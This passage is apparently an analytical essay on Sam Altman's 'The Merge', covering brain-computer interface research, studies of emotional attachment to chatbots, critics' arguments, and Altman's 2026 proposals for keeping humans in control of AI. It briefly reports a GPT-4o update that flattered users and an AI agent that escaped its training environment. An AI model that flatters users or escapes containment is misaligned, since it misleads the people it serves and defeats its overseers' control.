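1. Neurons that fire receive more blood.
2. The device sends sound waves into the brain, and they scatter off red blood cells.
3. A computer turns the echoes into a map of blood flow, which shows where neurons have been active.

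Norman says ultrasound can image large parts of the brain, perhaps all of it, at a resolution of 100 microns, or a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of cortex that size contains dozens of neurons. Blood flow also takes a second or more to respond, which is slow for typing or speaking.

Merge Labs hopes to get around this by putting specially designed proteins into neurons to make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Biologists already do something similar in animals with proteins that glow, and Shapiro's laboratory has been developing versions that respond to sound. If this worked, it would combine the coverage of ultrasound with some of the speed and precision of electrodes.

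Several parts of the plan do not exist yet. The company has not said how the proteins would get into the brain, but Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, which gives cells the instructions to make a protein. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might also sit on the dura, the membrane between the skull and the brain. The "less invasive" device would then still require surgery, though it would spare the brain tissue, and new genes in the user's neurons. Bostrom's doubt that healthy people would widely accept implants applies to this device too.

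Getting sound through the skull is a separate problem. According to Aleph, the best results so far came from people with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 the company published a detailed image taken through an intact skull, but it showed blood vessels rather than thoughts.

### What the devices can do so far

*Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry on the anonymous tracking site BCI Intel, lists Merge Labs' device as pre-clinical, with no published human data. Blania has said the work will probably take many years.

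Electrode implants are further along but are still medical devices. They let paralysed people move cursors and robot arms, and help some people who have lost their speech to communicate. Neuralink's trial group is small, though large for this field. Paradromics, an American rival, placed a temporary version of its implant in a patient during epilepsy research in 2025, and has since begun a study called Connect-One to test whether the implant can restore communication. Qian Tongxin (2026), writing for the business outlet Yicai, described an implant by the company Neuracle as the only implanted BCI approved in China.

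Doctors know little about the long-term safety of these implants. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published evidence as patients began using implants at home. The study groups are small, and long-term monitoring is incomplete. Some patients appear in more than one study, so adding up the participants would overstate how many people have tried the technology. Tu also counts as a harm the loss of an ability that a patient has come to depend on, which can happen if a device stops working. A successful merge would increase that risk, because people who relied more on the device would lose more if it failed.

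Devices that need no surgery are easier to try but do less. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (October 2026) reported that unresponsive patients in intensive care could control a computer tone using electrodes on the scalp. That could be the start of a way for people who cannot move or speak to answer a doctor's questions, but it offers a healthy person nothing more than a button would.

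Investors are funding ultrasound anyway. Qian reported that Gestala, a Chinese start-up, raised 570 million yuan within about six months of its founding, and plans to treat chronic pain first and sell consumer electronics much later. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 for an ultrasound device that needs no implant, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). The funding is evidence that people who know the field are interested in the approach, but not that it works. Nine years after *The Merge*, no healthy person can buy a device that connects their thoughts to an AI at anything like the speed Musk and Altman had in mind.

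### Close friends with a chatbot

The essay's other route to a merge needed no new hardware, and it has progressed much further. Altman wrote in 2017 that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot", five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The Gentle Singularity* he seemed to rule this out, writing that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they are hard-wired to care about other people and "don't care very much about machines".

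Two months later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and many users protested the loss of a model they were attached to. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman wrote on X that this attachment felt different from, and stronger than, people's attachment to earlier kinds of technology.

The best experiment on what such attachment does to people came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning each to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The voices seemed to help at first compared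 with text, but the advantage faded with heavy use.

The link with heavy use is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether using one at all does harm. The average participant also spent only about five minutes a day on it, too little to suggest a close friendship. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study by Phang and colleagues (2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Together, these findings suggest that some users did become closely attached, but that this was uncommon.

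In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Six weeks later, Altman criticized social media feeds for the same fault. People may find a friendly, flattering chatbot harder to give up than a feed.

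## The dispute over replacement and human control in 2026

During 2026 Altman repeatedly said that people must stay in control of AI, while his critics quoted *The Merge* as evidence that he expected AI to replace humans. The essay barely describes what life would be like for people who merged or for those who refused, so readers have imagined it themselves.

### Keeping a grasp on the world

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made the best case for a merge in *Humanity's Next Leap*, a post on Hyperdimensional. He mentions the federal government of 2024 and describes Apple's Vision Pro headset as not yet on sale, which dates the post to January 2024. His argument avoids the weakest part of Altman's, though he was not answering the critics of 2026.

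Ball argues that people could hardly follow a long chain of causes before they could look at their thoughts on a page, so writing made new kinds of thinking possible. He expects AI to do something similar. He predicts that everyone will have an expert assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred people and then a thousand. These systems will deal with one another in ways their owners may not understand in detail, so people could lose their understanding of the world even if no AI is hostile to them. Ball thinks they will need further breakthroughs to keep understanding it, and that one of these will be a closer fusion of people and machines.

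The fusion he has in mind is fairly modest. He writes about earphones that remix surrounding sounds, headsets that rebuild what the wearer sees, and scalp electrodes whose crude signals AI can interpret. He even allows that a better user interface might be enough.

This argument is much stronger because it does not need the conflict premise. It still has the bottleneck problem that niplav raised, because even with a better connection, a person would be very slow compared with a thousand tireless employees. Ball concedes that nobody knows whether fusion would let people keep pace, and claims only that they may lose their primacy if they don't try. His comparison with writing also overlooks that AI agents, unlike words on a page, keep acting while their owners are asleep.

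### Two extinctions

The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the hostile Truthdig article in spring 2026, thinks Altman's best case is a form of human extinction. In July, Torres developed this argument in The Nation, in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

Torres starts from Altman's claim that two species competing for dominance will fight unless they form one team. A superintelligence cannot turn into a biological human, so Torres concludes that humans would have to become digital. A mind running as software would have no body, would not age and could share memories directly with other minds. Torres calls such beings "digital posthumans" and counts them as a new species. If everybody became a digital posthuman, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, just as if the AI had killed everyone.

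Torres has some good evidence about what Altman wants, including the 2016 interview, the Nectome deposit and a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Altman told them that winning means that "people crazy uplevel" and the science-fiction future comes true "for all of us". He also talked about levelling people up in 2016, so he has apparently wanted radical enhancement for at least ten years.

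The argument wrongly infers that one team must be one species. Altman defined the team by whether its members care about one another's well-being, which creatures made of different materials could presumably do. The essay's examples, electrodes and friendly chatbots, both leave the human body alive, and the idea of uploading comes only from the 2016 interview. His 2026 remark about upleveling does not mention uploading either, although Torres interprets it as a reference to uploading.

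Torres also claims in Truthdig that Altman thinks the AI and the people who merge with it will enslave those who refuse, who will then die out. But Altman's remark about enslavement was about a future with no merge at all, and he said that people might enslave the AI instead. He also described humanity fading into a side branch of evolution as the alternative to a successful merge. He does not discuss in the essay what happens to people who stay out while others join, so the prediction that they would do badly is Torres's, though it may be right.

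Torres's two articles treat friendship with a chatbot differently. In Truthdig, Torres says that it doesn't sound like a true merge. In The Nation, Torres presents it as the way Altman thinks a merge might begin, with uploading as the full version. Altman had offered friendship and electrodes as alternatives. Torres arranges remarks from different years as stages of a single plan. Altman may well hope that things go that way, but neither the essay nor the interview contains the plan.

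The word "extinction" usually suggests that everyone dies, but in the case Torres describes, the species could end while each person carried on in another form. Many people would find that repellent, but it would kill nobody. Alternatively, uploading might destroy the person and leave behind a convincing copy, so that everyone who uploaded would have killed themselves by mistake. How bad Torres's scenario would be depends largely on which of these is true.

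### Would an uploaded person be the same person?

Susan Schneider's worry that people might lose their identity through enhancement is much more serious for uploading than for an implant. Suppose a clinic scans a customer's brain without harming it and starts a program with all of the customer's memories. The customer goes home. The program remembers walking into the clinic and believes that it is the customer. Most people would say that it is mistaken. If the scan had destroyed the brain, as Nectome's procedure would, the customer would not be alive to contradict the program, but it is hard to see how killing the customer could make the program's belief true.

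The usual reply is that a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter. The body replaces much of its material during a lifetime. Psychological-continuity theories, which descend from John Locke, hold that someone survives as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in an overlapping chain. On this view, a person would survive in a computer if the chain continued there.

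Copying is awkward for this theory. Two programs made from one scan would both continue the chain, but they cannot both be the original person, because they are not the same as each other. A defender can add that a person survives only if there is just one successor. But then a customer's survival depends on whether a technician in another room has made a second copy, which seems absurd. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters, and that having a successor with the right psychological connections is about as good as ordinary survival.

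Philosophers still disagree about whether an uploaded copy would be the same person, and experience with uploading would not settle it. A successful copy would sincerely report that the procedure had worked, whether or not the original person had died. This is a strong reason to be wary of uploading but a much weaker objection to electrodes, since someone with a cochlear implant keeps the same brain and nobody doubts that they are still the same person.

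A merge might also leave fewer people. Torres expects that if uploaded minds swap memories, they will dissolve into a single hive mind. In its August 2026 commentary, the Foundation for American Innovation took Altman's "one team" to imply ever more humans and machines, but suggested that extreme technology might instead push people to consolidate. The examples are mostly from fiction, such as Greg Egan's story "Closer", in which two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and end up as one digital being.

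The commentary points to a real ambiguity in the word "merge", although novels are poor evidence of what people will do and Altman did not write about numbers in the essay. A team whose members care about one another needs at least two members. If merging left only one mind, conflict would be impossible because nobody else would be left to disagree, not because of the mutual care Altman asked for.

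### Who gets in, and who can stay out

Torres's questions about access apply whether or not Altman secretly favours uploading. In *The Nation*, Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds and who would get the chance to join. Torres answers that technology billionaires would never let the masses in, since these billionaires already live in gated communities and build bunkers. Torres cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who argues in *Survival of the Richest* (2022) that the very rich see uploading as an escape from a world they are wrecking.

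Torres is too sure about this. Companies make a lot of money by selling technology to everybody, and Altman's stated hope was for "all of us". But that hope doesn't ensure wide access, and a device that needed surgery and expensive gene therapy would reach rich people first. For uploaded minds, who owns the computer seems a bigger problem than who gets uploaded, because whoever controlled it could alter the people on it or switch them off. Torres imagines an immortal autocrat torturing digital prisoners forever, and software that does not age would make that possible.

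Torres and Ball share some concerns about consent, although Ball supports the engineers. Torres says that most people would not choose to become digital. Ball is most worried about whether anyone will be able to opt out, and he wants people to be free to refuse for medical, family, religious or other personal reasons. But he expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and he doubts that markets alone would protect the losers. Someone who accepts an implant to keep a job has not consented very freely.

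Ball therefore thinks governments would eventually have to protect people who refuse to merge, even though he distrusts early regulation and considers merging a personal decision. He also wants stronger protection for personal data, and asks how subpoenas and search warrants should work once devices record what happens in someone's mind. Altman addresses none of this in *The Merge*, though his call for worldwide coordination would be the natural place to do so.

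### What Altman said in 2026

On 26 April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that AI would give people more capability and agency, but that this outcome was not guaranteed. On 1 May he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres thinks Altman meant to calm people frightened by layoffs.

In an August podcast, Altman expressed a more specific concern about control, that a few companies or people would end up deciding for everyone else. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he said that people should "deeply control the future" and that society and the model would evolve together, repeating the idea of "co-evolution" from his earlier essays.

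In September, Altman began to talk about limiting AI development. He agreed with Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, that companies needed to "pace the frontier". He also told the United Nations Security Council that developers should train a system only if they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) reported these remarks alongside an early November post in which he wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

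In an interview with the New York Times on 18 November, Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", though they differed about the risks and safeguards.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published a joint proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human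 understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

That reason is new and matters for the merge. In 2017 Altman feared a rival that would try to dominate, and in 2025 he relied on alignment to make superintelligence safe. By November 2026 he no longer thought alignment was enough, because people could lose control of even an aligned system. His concern resembles Ball's worry about a world too complicated to follow.

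### A limit that can rise

In January 2024, Ball wrote that somebody would eventually need to limit the growth of machine intelligence, and asked whether Altman, among others, knew when or how. He saw no sign that anyone did. He also thought hard limits would require governments to police software by force worldwide, and he suspected that humanity would "roll the dice" for the time being.

The November proposal answers only part of his question. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian specialist in online learning, wrote in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh,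 because a laboratory that had to prove its safeguards to an independent judge might have to stop. Without a judge, though, each laboratory would decide for itself when it was confident enough to continue.

The limit applies to the gap between AI and human ability. If H is the level of human ability and g is the largest gap that people can safely manage, laboratories may build AI up to H + g. Better safety methods would raise this ceiling by increasing g, and anything that made people more capable would raise it by increasing H. Altman wrote in a post on X that the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

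He connected this to brain interfaces himself a week later, in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December. According to an edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said that the ceiling need not be permanent. Human ability could rise as machines got better at explaining complicated knowledge, or through advances in biology and technologies such as brain-computer interfaces. He said it was important to control the difference between human and machine ability.

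So enhancement still has a place in Altman's thinking, but for a different reason. In 2017 he argued that people had to merge with AI because nobody could stop superhuman AI from arriving. He now expects laboratories to hold AI back, and enhancing people is one way to let it advance further. This also gives Altman an interest in both AI and human enhancement, since OpenAI would have to obey the limit and Merge Labs' devices might one day help to raise it.

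It is unclear how anyone would measure the human side. OpenAI suggests tracking AI with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity can be used to compare models, but it would be of very little use for judging whether a person with an implant had become better at understanding what a superintelligence was doing. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, a test that is more relevant but harder to quantify.

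### Has he changed his mind?

Altman says he has changed his view, at least about speed. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the a16z interview he described himself as a natural accelerationist and called his support for a cap a regretful conclusion. He thought the world was on the eve of the singularity. He was not very confident that things would go well for people if AI built better versions of itself without restraint, the process Good had called an intelligence explosion. He wanted shared limits on how fast and how far that process could go.

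By its own account, OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from the restricted environment in which OpenAI was training it. The company said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading laboratory can stop for a while when it wants to, though it does not refute Altman's claim that superhuman AI will arrive eventually.

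This is arguably a change of emphasis instead. In March 2015, Altman had proposed safeguards beyond a certain checkpoint, and the thresholds of 2026 look much like a return to that idea, with an agreement among laboratories in place of a new government agency. He asked for worldwide coordination even in *The Merge*. In the November statement, he and Brockman still called it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. The older claim was about whether a technology will ever exist, and the newer one is about how quickly companies should build it, so a person could consistently believe both.

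Altman's audience has changed since 2017, when he wrote the short essay for a blogging platform. In 2026 he was addressing the Security Council and a public worried about its jobs, while running one of the companies people were worried about. Landymore remarked sarcastically that it was a pity nobody was in a position to slow AI down. Free Press Journal cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace. In the a16z interview, Altman criticised the industry for seeming to offer people material abundance in exchange for their freedom, which he compared to life as a happy pet. He called this both a failure of communication and the wrong direction for the technology.

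Audience doesn't explain everything, because Altman also defended the cap on the a16z podcast, which is about as friendly to accelerationists as any venue he could have found. The evidence is consistent with his having really changed his mind about whether laboratories should limit AI, while still wanting to enhance people about as much as he did in 2016. He has largely stopped telling people in public that they need to merge to survive.
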